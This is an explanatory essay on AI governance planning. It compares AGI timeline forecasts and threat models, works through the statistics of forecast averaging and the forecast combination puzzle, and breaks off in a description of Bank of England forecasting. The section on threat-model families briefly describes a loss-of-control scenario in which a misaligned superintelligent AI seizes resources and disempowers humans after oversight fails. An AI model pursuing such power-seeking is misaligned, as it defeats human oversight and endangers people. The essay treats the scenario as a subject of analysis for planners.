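# Combining competing risk models and capability forecasts in AI governance planning

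## What rival views of AI must planners choose between, and what is a planning error?

AI governance planning means deciding in advance what governments, AI companies and funders will do about AI systems that do not exist yet, including which offices to staff, which rules to draft and which research to fund. Planners rely on predictions of what AI will be able to do by a given date, and on accounts of how AI could cause serious harm. These contradict one another, sometimes by decades, and few have a track record because most of the events they concern have not happened. Central banks, weather services and epidemiologists have a related problem, and they often run several models side by side and combine the results with expert judgement. It is unclear whether doing this would help AI planners, partly because it might improve the accuracy of their forecasts, the results of their plans, or both,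 and improving one would not guarantee improving the other.

When a government should fund a national unit for responding to AI incidents depends on how AI develops. Such a unit would need engineers and investigators who can get into a company's systems within hours, with legal powers to act on what they find, and it would take years to set up. If AI systems that can do AI research by themselves arrive in 2027, as some forecasters now expect, the government is already late. If they are thirty years off, a unit founded today will spend most of its existence on minor cases, with staff and money that a cyber-defence agency could have used. A third view is that AI matters a great deal but spreads slowly through banks, clinics and power companies, in which case the money probably belongs with the regulators who already know those institutions.

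### Forecast error and planning error

A *threat model* describes how AI could cause serious harm, including who or what would cause it, by which steps, and under which conditions. For example, one might describe how a small group without laboratory training could use a chatbot to plan the release of a pathogen if the chatbot's safeguards failed and the group could buy the materials. A *capability forecast* predicts what AI systems will be able to do by a given date. Most threat models depend on a capability forecast because at least one of their steps requires an AI system with a particular capability. The forecast alone does not predict what harm would follow.

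Models are *incompatible* when their core assumptions cannot all be true, so at most one, and possibly none, describes the world correctly.

*Forecast error* is the gap between what someone predicted and what happened. *Planning error* is the extra cost of the plan chosen over the plan that would have been best for what happened. Decision theorists call it regret. If C(a, w) is the total cost of plan a when the world turns out to be w, the planning error is

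R(a, w) = C(a, w) − the lowest cost that any available plan would have had in w.

One of the two errors can occur without the other, as an example with invented numbers shows. It is January 2027, and the unit takes three years to build and then costs $100 million a year to run. A severe incident will happen in July 2030 and do $1 billion of damage if the unit is open, or $5 billion if it is not. If running costs are counted up to the incident, the best plan in hindsight opens the unit just before July 2030.

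Agency A forecasts the incident for July 2031, a year after it actually happens, which is a good forecast by the standards of this field. The agency schedules its office to open in January 2031, six months before the forecast date, so the office is unfinished when the incident happens in July 2030. Its planning error is $4 billion. Agency B forecasts July 2028, two years too early. It cannot be ready by then, so it starts at once and opens in January 2030. Its planning error is half a year of running costs, or $50 million. Agency B's planning error is one eightieth of Agency A's, even though its forecast is off by twice as much.

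The agencies' results differ because of lead time and because being late costs far more here than being early. A forecast error measured in years counts early and late the same. Agency B's haste isn't good in itself, because if the incident had come in July 2045, both agencies would have paid about $1.5 billion for an idle unit.

Real planning errors are harder to count than these. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research organisation RAND, point out that the harm from preparing too late is vivid and traceable to a cause, while the harm from preparing too early is diffuse. The latter includes compliance costs that favour large incumbents over startups, and research that nobody pursued and so can't be counted. A government reviewing its planning errors would probably notice where it had prepared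 too late and miss many of the cases where it had prepared too early. Sarma and colleagues also note that two decision-makers who accept the same forecast may reasonably act differently, because they differ in what they value, what they can do and how much risk they will bear.

### Three positions on the pace of AI

Most of the public argument concerns *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which Sarma and colleagues define as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They sort expert opinion into three archetypes and trace the differences to three *cruxes*, empirical questions whose answers change the timeline. Their report is useful here for showing how the views differ. It synthesizes other people's forecasts, and language models drafted most of its text while the human authors directed and checked the work.

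*Scaling maximalists* expect AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. They think current architectures will get there with more computing power, more data and AI help with the research, and that better algorithms are helpful but not essential. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed public statement of this position in their scenario *AI 2027*. They predict that superhuman AI will have a larger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. When they published it, they considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI an even chance, were somewhat later, so a planner who took 2027 as the middle of their range misread them.

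*Paradigm-shift advocates* accept that deep learning is part of the route to AGI but deny that scaling it will be enough. Some expect a few targeted inventions to close the gap, with AGI arriving in the 2030s or 2040s, while others expect more radical departures from current methods and dates in the 2050s or later. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award laureate, argues that language models lack a model of the world, grounding in the senses and the capacity to plan, and has proposed a different architecture that learns by observation. He estimated that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", with a long tail beyond that.

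*Economic skeptics* may accept an early date for AGI in the laboratory, but they doubt that it will transform the economy quickly, because factories, regulators, firms and voters all take time. They expect the transformation in the 2040s or later.

The capability crux between the maximalists and the paradigm-shift camp is whether scaling existing architectures will suffice. The evidence that it will comes from scaling laws, under which a model's error falls predictably as computing power and data grow. These laws have held over several orders of magnitude. Critics cite failures on tasks unlike anything in the training data, and a finite supply of good human text. By one estimate, language models will exhaust that supply some time between 2026 and 2032. Sarma and colleagues expect the best evidence to come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more. Both camps predict higher benchmark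 scores from such runs, so the scores alone can't show which camp is right. Planners would also need to know whether the gains carry over to new kinds of problems.

Historical precedent supports the skeptics on the diffusion crux, which is how fast AGI-level systems would change the economy. Productivity gains from electrifying American factories lagged adoption by two to four decades. Their opponents reply that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and that a sufficiently capable system, unlike an electric motor, could help with its own deployment. This crux may be the hardest to resolve step by step, because little economic change today is consistent with both slow diffusion and the early years of fast diffusion.

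The takeoff crux is how fast AI will improve once it matches people at key cognitive tasks. Some expect visible, continuous improvement over years. Others expect AI research done by AI to compress years of progress into months, perhaps inside a laboratory before outsiders notice. A third group expects shortages of hardware, data or ideas to slow progress even when AI does all the research.

New evidence on this last crux arrived on 5 November 2026. METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had placed four researchers at the AI company Anthropic for eleven weeks. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), they concluded that, measured by scores on well-specified tests, AI development there was running at very roughly twice its earlier pace, mostly because of AI models. METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times. *AI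 R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, says the earlier pace was that of March 2024 to October 2025, and adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration.

The finding is serious, but outsiders can barely check it. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, including the analysis of bottlenecks, saying it would help competitors. Without that analysis, it is hard to tell how strongly the finding counts against people who expect bottlenecks. Self-reports are a poor substitute. In METR's 2025 randomised trial, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. The tools have changed since then, but the gap between belief and measurement is a reason to give less weight to staff surveys, such as the April 2026 survey in which Anthropic employees put their speed-up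 at about four times.

A scaling maximalist and someone at the far end of the paradigm-shift camp cannot both be right, because they disagree about whether scaling current methods is enough to reach AGI. A scaling maximalist and an economic skeptic can both be right about what happens in the laboratory, and may disagree only about what happens outside it. Two positions on capability, two on diffusion and three on takeoff give twelve combinations in principle, but the archetypes Sarma and colleagues describe cover only four, counting the two ends of the paradigm-shift camp separately. A planner who tests a plan against only those four leaves out, for instance, a world in which capability improves slowly and every improvement spreads immediately.

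### Families of threat model

Whom the incident unit should hire depends on the harm it expects, not just on dates. The positions divide differently over harm than over dates.

*Misuse* models start with a person, group or state, for whom AI lowers the cost or skill needed to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) gives the example of a system whose ability to help a researcher analyse a biological dataset may also lower barriers to harmful experiments. The report uses a common national security formula in which risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. Halving any one term halves the risk, so a government that cannot stop attackers from getting the tools can still reduce the risk by protecting targets or improving recovery. A unit built to address misuse needs cyber and biosecurity investigators.

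In *loss of control*, the AI system itself causes the harm. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) takes its version from a manifesto by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-established organisation concerned with extinction risk. In MIRI's account, developers build an AI that surpasses human intelligence but whose goals do not match human well-being, and it gathers resources and control until it disempowers or kills people, "either directly or as a side-effect of other operations". MIRI wants an international "off switch". The model's conditions are demanding, because somebody has to build such a system, its goals have to be wrong, and oversight has to fail. If they hold, a response unit that arrives after the incident is of little use, and the money should go into access and the power to intervene before release.

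*Gradual social harm* builds up without any single incident. Critical AI scholars describe surveillance, exploited labour and racial bias that already exist and grow as employers, police forces and hospitals adopt AI with little democratic oversight. Oldenburg and Papyshev credit this perspective with informing the EU's AI Act. Their source for the perspective is the Distributed AI Research Institute, which wants the people affected to have the right to refuse a harmful system even when it works. An emergency unit would hardly notice most of these harms, but complaint statistics and audits might reveal them.

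People who hold that AI is a *normal technology* see it as a powerful general-purpose tool, comparable to steam or electricity, that institutions can manage with effort. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor named the view in a 2025 essay. The Federation of American Scientists lists the risks associated with it: uneven spread, systems that fail in use, people trusting a machine's output too readily, and more people gaining dangerous abilities. The last of these is also a misuse risk, so the families overlap.

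Planners must also consider two further views. On what the Federation calls the "mirage" view, current AI is overhyped, and the dangers are fraud, premature deployment, wasted capital and distracted policymakers. This view adds to the RAND map, in which Sarma and colleagues mostly assume that investment and progress continue. Accelerationists, whom Oldenburg and Papyshev represent with the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto, see restraint as the source of harm, because stagnation and overregulation keep people from the abundance that technology would bring. Their view is less a threat model of AI than a claim about the harm that preparation does, which counts as a cost in the formula for planning error.

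Misuse, biased hiring software and a badly tested hospital system can all do damage in the same year, so accounts of these risks are compatible, and their proponents compete mainly for money and attention. The real conflict is between the normal-technology and loss-of-control views, because their holders disagree about whether people will still be able to correct AI systems as those systems improve. Oldenburg and Papyshev object that all the camps they read treat the future as more settled than it is, which narrows the policies anyone considers. They analysed one text per camp, so their evidence is stronger for those three influential documents than for the many people who roughly agree with each.

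### What the current forecasts predict

The newest forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario. On 10 November 2026, five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027. Sarma and colleagues collected the other forecasts below. Metaculus is a website that aggregates its users' predictions, and the Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts.

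| Forecaster and date | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026, in Lifland and colleagues | A company would rather rely solely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down |
| Metaculus users, early 2026, in Sarma and colleagues | AGI by the site's own criteria, a lower bar than many definitions | Median about 2033 |
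| Forecasting Research Institute panel, November 2025, in Sarma and colleagues | AI's effect on society by 2040 | Median expert: comparable to a "technology of the century" |
| AI researchers, survey of 2023, in Sarma and colleagues | Machines outperform humans at every task | Median 2047 |
| The same survey | Full automation of labour | Median 2116 |

Forecasts of this kind can change faster than a government can build. In late 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the AI 2027 scenario, had pushed his estimate for AGI back from about 2027 to about 2030. In April 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company reaches that milestone when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software. In August he gave the Superhuman AI Researcher an even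 chance of arriving before 2029, and by November he and his co-authors thought 2027 likely. If a unit takes three years to set up, a dozen such quarterly updates will come out before it opens.

### Disagreement over words and disagreement over the world

Experts disagree much less than the nearly ninety-year spread in the table's last column implies. The last two rows come from the same survey, and the 69 years between them reflect a change in the question. Sarma and colleagues interpret full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain part of the gap, though question wording can itself shift answers by a decade or more.

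They separate three stages that forecasters tend to treat as one: a capability exists, usually inside the company that developed it; people use it widely in products and work; and it measurably changes productivity, jobs or security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. The choice of stage affects plans. In wargames held in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they believed they had. The first stage probably matters most for the incident unit, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it.

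Forecasts can also depend on unstated conditions. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project decided that its forecasts would from then on assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, some of its forecasters had made this assumption, while the group's published notes had implied the opposite. A government cannot treat a date forecast on this assumption as its own best guess of what will happen, because it must also allow for laws, pauses and accidents, including some of its own making. If a slowdown does come, the forecast cannot be scored in the ordinary way.

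Much disagreement remains even after accounting for these differences. The Millennium Prize Problems are a short list of famous mathematical problems, and there is little room to dispute what counts as solving one. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in 2025 how likely AI was to solve one by 2040, the top quarter of experts said 81 percent or more and the bottom quarter said 30 percent or less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi uses the AI Futures Project's own milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, and puts the chance of its arrival in 2027 at somewhat under half, while the project's forecasters think it likely. Even within the project, Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland have shared a model and a definition and still expected the Automated Coder at different times. In an explanation published by the AI Futures Project, Lifland guessed that the biggest difference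 outside the model's explicit parameters was "a pure vibes-level difference" about how far to extrapolate progress in coding agents.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) is the best attempt to measure what such disagreements consist of. The researchers used a set of language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI risk, and the premises behind each, from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. They then paired optimistic with pessimistic arguments on the same topic and looked for the premises where the two sides first disagreed. On existential risk, 40 percent of these root disagreements were about causal claims ("a network of good AI systems could contain a bad one"), 26 percent about forecasts, 19 percent about current facts, 11 percent about values and about 4 percent about definitions. On jobs, forecasts made up 48 percent. In arguments about AI companions, values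 and definitions of real human connection seemed to play a larger part, though the sample was too small to be sure.

That 4 percent probably understates the role of definitions. Koçak and colleagues searched for root disagreements only in pairs whose conclusions contradicted each other, and two people who mean different things by AGI may not contradict each other. Conclusions were contradictory in 82 percent of the opposed pairs on existential risk, but in only 26 percent of those on companionship. The sample also consisted of podcast guests, who argue differently from forecasters who make numerical predictions about dates. Still, the result fits what RAND's reviewers concluded from their reading, that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

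When forecasts define their terms differently, planners need to translate them into common terms before *pooling* them, which means merging them into one number or one probability distribution. Averaging 2027, 2033 and 2116 from the table above would not give a forecast of any particular event. Disagreements about causes and forecasts remain after translation, and these are the ones for which a planner might want several models.

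Not all of those affect the plan, however. Suppose that, in the example of the invented incident unit, the severe incident will come in either July 2030 or July 2045. Starting now risks $1.55 billion in needless running costs over fifteen and a half years, while waiting until the 2040s risks $4 billion in avoidable damage. Starting now has the lower expected planning error if the chance of the early date exceeds about 28 percent. Two forecasters who put that chance at 45 and 60 percent should both tell the government to start now, despite their disagreement. A third who puts it at 10 percent should tell the government to wait.

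## Why does an average of forecasts often beat its members?

The simplest way to pool forecasts is equal weighting, which means taking their plain average. Part of its success follows from the algebra of squared errors and holds whether the forecasts come from careful models or from guesses. The rest depends on how the forecasters' errors relate to one another, which is harder to know.

### What averaging guarantees

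Suppose several forecasters predict the same quantity. Write xᵢ for the forecast of forecaster i, m for the average of all the forecasts, and y for the value that turns out to be true. Each forecaster's error splits into the distance from the forecast to the average and the distance from the average to the truth:

xᵢ − y = (xᵢ − m) + (m − y)

Squaring both sides gives

(xᵢ − y)² = (xᵢ − m)² + 2(xᵢ − m)(m − y) + (m − y)²

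Now average this over all the forecasters. The middle term vanishes, because the distances above and below an average cancel out. What remains rearranges to

(m − y)² = average of (xᵢ − y)² − average of (xᵢ − m)²

The squared error of an average forecast equals the average squared error of its members minus their spread, measured as their average squared distance from the average forecast. The spread is never negative, so the average forecast's squared error is never larger than the members' average squared error, and it is smaller whenever they disagree. Averaging forecasts that disagree therefore gives a smaller squared error than one should expect from picking a member at random. The best member can still be more accurate than the average.

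For example, two forecasters might disagree about how fast AI's *time horizon* will grow. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. One forecaster expects it to double every four months and the other every seven, and both figures come from published readings of the trend. These forecasts equal 3.0 and 1.71 doublings per year, which average to 2.36. The squared errors depend on the true growth rate as follows.

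| True doublings per year | 4-month forecast | 7-month forecast | Average of the two squared errors | Averaged forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 1.65 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| 1.0 | 4.00 | 0.51 | 2.26 | 1.84 |

The last two columns differ by 0.41 in every row, apart from rounding, because that difference is the spread of the two forecasts, which does not depend on the truth. If the truth is 3.0, one forecast is exactly right and the average is less accurate. If the truth is 1.0, below both forecasts, the average has a much larger error than the seven-month forecast. The average beats both members only when the truth lies between about 2.04 and 2.68 doublings per year, or doubling times of roughly 4.5 to 5.9 months.

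The average also depends on the unit. Averaging doubling times of four and seven months gives 5.5 months, or 2.18 doublings per year, while averaging the rates gave 2.36. The identity holds in either unit, but it guarantees an improvement only in the unit the forecaster averages, so people who pool forecasts should average in the unit in which errors matter to them.

The guarantee extends to other measures of error, such as the size of the miss, as long as each further step away from the truth adds at least as much error as the step before. Planning error often does not meet that condition. In the invented example of the incident unit, Agency B forecast July 2028, two years too early, and its planning error was only $50 million. Suppose that another agency forecasts July 2034, is unprepared and loses $4 billion. The average of these two forecasts is July 2031, the same as Agency A's forecast,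 which led to a $4 billion loss. The two forecasts have an average squared error of 10, measured in years, and an average planning error of about $2 billion. The July 2031 forecast has a squared error of only 1, but a planning error of $4 billion.

### Why ten models may count as little more than one

The identity concerns a single outcome. How much averaging helps over many outcomes depends on whether the forecasters tend to err in the same direction.

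Assume that N forecasts are *unbiased*, meaning that their errors average out to zero in the long run, that each has error variance σ², and that any two have errors with correlation ρ. The variance of an average is the sum of all the variances and covariances divided by N². There are N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ², so the error variance of the equal average is

[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

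The expected squared error of an average of ten forecasts is 0.28σ² if their correlation is 0.2, and 0.82σ² if it is 0.8. In square-root terms, averaging cuts the typical error by 47 percent and 9 percent respectively. Ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Adding more forecasts with the same correlation hardly helps, because the term (1 − ρ)/N shrinks towards zero while ρ stays the same. Even a thousand would be equivalent to no more than 1.25 independent forecasts.

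Forecast errors are often highly correlated. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, explains that forecasters want errors that fall on opposite sides of the truth and cancel, but rarely get them, because most models use overlapping data and similar methods. Ten models of AI progress that all extrapolate the same record of time horizons share any flaws in that record. If the test tasks are tidier than real work, all ten overstate how much real work AI systems can do, and averaging does not reduce that part of the error.

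Correlation also makes agreement among models look more reassuring than it is. Under the same assumptions, the expected spread of the forecasts around their average is σ²(1 − ρ)(1 − 1/N). With ten forecasts, this is 0.72σ² at a correlation of 0.2 and 0.18σ² at 0.8. The more correlated models agree more closely even though their average is less accurate, so close agreement is good evidence only if the models could easily have disagreed.

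Adding variety for its own sake doesn't solve the problem, because a wild guess usually increases the members' average error by more than it increases the spread, which the identity subtracts. Wang and colleagues describe a selection procedure that accounts for both error and spread by dropping any model that does worse than a naive benchmark and then excluding pairs whose errors are highly correlated. They also suggest mixing statistical models, machine learning and human judgement, or giving the models different sources of information. Exact copies are the clearest case for such a procedure. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Qian, Rolling and colleagues, 2015) reports simulations in which adding a duplicate of one forecast to a pool of two made the simple average worse, since the duplicated forecast then counted twice.

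### Weights from past errors

Equal weighting seems wasteful if one forecaster has usually been more accurate than the other. Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, showed how to set the weights from past errors and tried several methods on two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers. The combined forecast could have a lower mean squared error than either set alone.

Give the first forecast the weight w and the second 1 − w. If both are unbiased, with error variances σ₁² and σ₂² and covariance σ₁₂, the combined forecast has the error variance

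w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)σ₁₂

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight that makes this as small as possible:

w* = (σ₂² − σ₁₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁₂)

When the errors are uncorrelated, σ₁₂ is zero and each forecast's weight is inversely proportional to its error variance. Correlation changes these weights substantially. Suppose the first forecast has an error variance of 1 and the second has 4, so the second forecast's typical error is twice as large.

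| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the first forecast | Error variance with best weights | Error variance with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | 0.80 | 2.05 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the best combination gives the second forecast a weight of zero. At 0.8, it gives it a weight of minus one third, because the second forecast then tends to miss in the same direction as the first, but by more. The gap between the two forecasts therefore suggests which way the first has missed, and the best combination adjusts the first forecast away from the second. Equal weighting does worse than the first forecast alone in every row.

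The same method works for any number of forecasts, but it requires the variance of each forecaster's errors and the covariance between the errors of every pair of forecasters. Two forecasts require three such numbers, and ten require 55. Nobody knows these numbers in advance, so whoever combines the forecasts must estimate them from past errors.

*Bayesian model averaging* weights models by how probable they are, given the data. If M₁ to M_N are the models, D is the data so far and y is the quantity to predict, then

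P(y | D) = Σᵢ P(Mᵢ | D) × P(y | D, Mᵢ)

and Bayes' theorem supplies the weights:

P(Mᵢ | D) = P(Mᵢ) P(D | Mᵢ) / Σⱼ P(Mⱼ) P(D | Mⱼ)

P(Mᵢ) is the probability the forecaster gave the model before seeing the data, and P(D | Mᵢ) is the probability of the data under that model. Suppose a forecaster starts with 50 percent each on the four-month and seven-month models of the time horizon, and a year of new measurements is three times as probable under the four-month model. The weights become 75 percent on the four-month model and 25 percent on the seven-month model, and the pooled forecast is 2.68 doublings per year. A sceptic who started with 20 percent on the four-month model ends at 43 percent and forecasts 2.27 doublings per year from the same data.

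Steel (2019) argues in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* that choosing a single model and ignoring the others makes people overconfident. He cites estimates of the net number of lives saved by each execution that ranged from minus 63.6 to plus 20.9, depending on what the researchers assumed about the causes of homicide. Anyone who used only one of those models would have reported a fairly definite answer. Influential papers on economic growth that tested few theories had concluded that institutions alone drove development, or that trade was dominant. Later work that averaged over a wider set of models found that geography, trade and institutions all mattered.

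Steel also warns that the weights are sensitive to prior assumptions, and that more data does not fix this. Part of the reason is that P(D | Mᵢ) averages the fit over every parameter value that the forecaster allowed. One forecaster might allow growth rates from 0 to 100 doublings per year and another only 0 to 5, each treating all allowed values as equally likely. If only values below 5 fit the data, the data are twenty times less probable under the first model than under the second, however long the record becomes.

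A second difficulty is that the method assumes that one of the models is true. As data accumulate, nearly all the weight moves to whichever model fits best, even if every model is wrong, and the forecaster is again relying on one model. In the example above, if the data favoured the four-month model by three to one in each of five years, its weight would rise from 50 percent to 99.6 percent.

### The forecast combination puzzle

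Weighting forecasts equally often works better in practice than weighting them by each forecaster's record, although in theory the record-based weights should do at least as well. Economists call this the *forecast combination puzzle*.

The name comes from Stock and Watson (2004), *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*. They forecast economic growth using quarterly data from 1959 to 1999 and up to 73 predictors per country, each of which produced its own forecast. These forecasts were unstable, and on average they did worse than an autoregression, a simple model that predicts growth from its own past. Combinations of them often did better than the autoregression. The most successful combinations, such as the plain mean, reacted least to how well each forecast had done recently.

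Calculating optimal weights for the 73 forecasts in their data set requires estimating 2,701 variances and covariances from 41 years of data, or 164 quarters. In *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Smith and Wallis (2009) attributed the puzzle to this kind of estimation error, and supported the explanation with simulations and a re-examination of earlier results by Stock and Watson. Suppose, for example, that equal weights are the best way to combine two forecasts. Weights estimated from a finite record will differ somewhat from one half, and any difference adds error. Smith and Wallis described the effect as small, but it is enough for the simple average to win because the possible gain from estimating weights is often small too.

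Suppose two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, and the second forecaster's mean squared error is 20 percent larger than the first's. The best weights are then 59 and 41 percent, and they reduce the expected squared error by about 1.1 percent compared with equal weights. But estimating one weight from T past outcomes raises the expected squared error by a fraction of roughly 1/T, if the errors are normally distributed and their pattern is stable. It therefore takes about 90 outcomes, or more than 22 years of quarterly forecasts, before estimated weights can be expected to beat equal weights. Combining more forecasts requires estimating more weights, and the added error grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights.

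Smith and Wallis supported the common advice that follows from this, which is to ignore the covariances and estimate only the size of each forecaster's errors. Qian and colleagues compared weights estimated with and without the covariances, using the quarterly US Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1968 to 1990. They combined 13 or 14 forecasters' predictions of growth, inflation and unemployment, and estimated the first weights from only about 22 quarters of data. Weights from a full regression, which takes the covariances into account, gave 1.64 to 2.17 times the squared error of the simple average. Weights based only on the size of each forecaster's past errors gave 0.95 to 1.00 times the simple average's squared error. The researchers filled gaps in the survey with estimated values, but that alone can't explain a doubling of the squared error.

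Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) offer a rival explanation in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*. They argue that the usual statistical tests are too weak to tell good weights from equal ones. In a simulation where the best weight was 0.25, well away from the equal weight of 0.5, a test with fewer than 1,000 observations detected the advantage of estimated weights less than half the time. Many studies that report no significant advantage for estimated weights may therefore have missed a real one. But weak tests don't explain the regression results from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, where estimated weights did far worse than equal ones. Estimation error probably accounts for the severe failures, and weak tests for some of the findings of no significant difference.

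As a remedy, Frazier and colleagues propose estimating the weights and the models' own parameters together, instead of fitting each model first and the weights afterwards. This requires access to the models, so a planner who has only a published date from each group of forecasters can't do it.

In a third account, Qian and colleagues attribute much of the puzzle to how researchers choose their cases. Analysts usually discard poor models before combining the rest, and equal weights are close to the best ones when the remaining models are about equally good. In one of their simulations, a method that learns which model has been best beat the simple average by 5.5 percent when the pool held the top 80 percent of the models, but by only 0.2 percent when it held the top 10 percent. They also suspect publication bias, because researchers are less likely to write up the unsurprising result that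 a sophisticated method beat a simple average.

An older study provides evidence against the puzzle. Winkler and Makridakis (1983), in an article also called *The Combination of Forecasts*, tested five ways of estimating weights and found that two gave more accurate forecasts than the unweighted average. Wang and colleagues report that in this study, too, the methods that ignored correlations did better than those that tried to account for them.

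Forecasting competitions provide a larger test, and the organisers keep the outcomes hidden until the entries are in. In the first M-competition, which Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon ran with 1,001 data series, the simple average outperformed the individual models. The M4 competition used 100,000 series. Wang and colleagues report that an equally weighted combination came third on the yearly series, and that the median of four simple models came sixth overall for point forecasts, competing against entries that used machine learning.

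The second-place entry in M4 used learned weights. Its designers measured 42 statistical features of each series, such as properties of its trend, and trained a machine-learning model to use those features to weight nine standard forecasting methods. The model could learn these weights because it trained on all the series at once, which gave it a vast number of examples of which method suited which kind of series. This fits the estimation-error explanation, in which estimated weights do worse than equal weights when the record is short but can do better when there are many comparable cases. Forecasts of AGI have no comparable cases with known outcomes.

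### When pooling fails

A *shared bias* survives averaging intact. If every forecast is too high by an average of b, the expected squared error of their equal average is

b² + σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

Adding models can reduce only the second term. The last row of the table of doubling times shows this for a single outcome. Both forecasts were above the truth, so their average was too. Their spread was 0.41, the same as when the truth lay between them, so disagreement among forecasters doesn't indicate that the truth lies between their forecasts. When past forecasts can be compared with outcomes, forecasters can measure a steady bias and subtract it. For events that have never happened, they can measure the bias only afterwards.

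*Structural breaks* are lasting changes in the process that produces the outcomes. If models fail in different ways after a break, averaging them limits the damage, which Wang and colleagues give as one reason combinations succeed. But weights that reflect the old conditions can be misleading in the new ones, and if every model learned from data before the break, they may all go wrong together. This could happen in AI, given the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic. Forecasts that extrapolate the older trend would all be too slow, and so would their average.

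Estimating weights from only recent data can help some methods and hurt others. Qian and colleagues simulated a series of 150 periods whose behaviour changed twice, and combined six simple models of it. Every method that estimated weights from the whole history did slightly worse than the simple average. When the researchers used only the latest 20 observations, the method that learns which model has been best cut the squared error to 0.95 times that of the simple average. With full regression weights, the error rose to 1.64 times that of the simple average, because 20 observations are too few to estimate six weights, although that figure varied a great deal between runs.

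Equal weighting also fails when one model is far better than the rest. Qian and colleagues analyse a case in which one forecaster has essentially the right model and the other always predicts a constant. If the predictable part of the outcome has five times the variance of the random noise, the good forecaster's long-run squared error is 1, in units of the noise variance, and the average's is 2.25. In a second case, each forecaster knows one of two independent causes of the outcome, and each cause contributes five times the variance of the noise. Either forecaster alone has a squared error of 6, and the average has 3.5. The average still counts each cause at half strength, so adding the two forecasts instead would reduce the squared error to 1.

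Averaging dilutes a very good forecast, and one very bad forecast can do as much harm to the average. If nine forecasters predict 3 doublings per year and a tenth predicts 30, the mean is 5.7 but the median is still 3. Francis Galton, who collected 787 guesses of the weight of an ox at a competition in 1906, preferred the median for a similar reason, and the median guess was within nine pounds of the true weight. Later studies have reached different conclusions about whether the mean or the median is generally more accurate.

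The equal average of two unbiased forecasts beats the better one only if the worse forecaster's typical error is not too much larger, and the limit depends on the correlation between their errors. The worse forecaster's typical error must be less than 73 percent larger when the errors are uncorrelated, about 30 percent at a correlation of 0.5, and about 11 percent at 0.8. When two forecasters use the same data, a planner may therefore do better to follow only the better one, even if they are almost equally good. Identifying the better one takes a long record. At a correlation of 0.8, with normally distributed errors, a planner needs about 270 outcomes for an 80 percent chance of detecting an 11 percent difference.

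## How do central banks combine models with judgement?

Central banks can check their forecasts against new outcomes every quarter, an advantage that forecasters of AI lack. They also have to act early, because a change in interest rates affects inflation more over the following one or two years than in the first few months. Most large central banks keep a *suite of models*, a standing collection of models that serve different purposes and act as checks on one another. But no central bank relies on models alone, as the former US Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke (2024) notes in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, his review of that bank's methods. They all use *judgement*, meaning that people adjust or weight the models' results using knowledge from outside the models.

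### One forecast round at the Bank of England

The nine members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee set the UK's interest rate, aiming to keep inflation close to 2 percent. Four times a year, the committee publishes a three-year forecast of inflation, growth and unemployment. Bernanke and his assistant spent three weeks at the Bank while it prepared the November 2023 forecast, a process he says takes about five weeks.

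Work on the forecast begins when the UK's statistics office releases the quarterly national accounts. Staff adjust the previous quarter's forecast for the new data and update four standard assumptions. Interest rates follow the path that financial markets imply, taxes and spending follow the government's announced plans, and energy prices follow futures prices. The exchange rate follows a path halfway between staying at its current value and moving as differences in interest rates between countries imply. The result is a *conditional forecast*, a prediction of what will happen if the assumptions hold.

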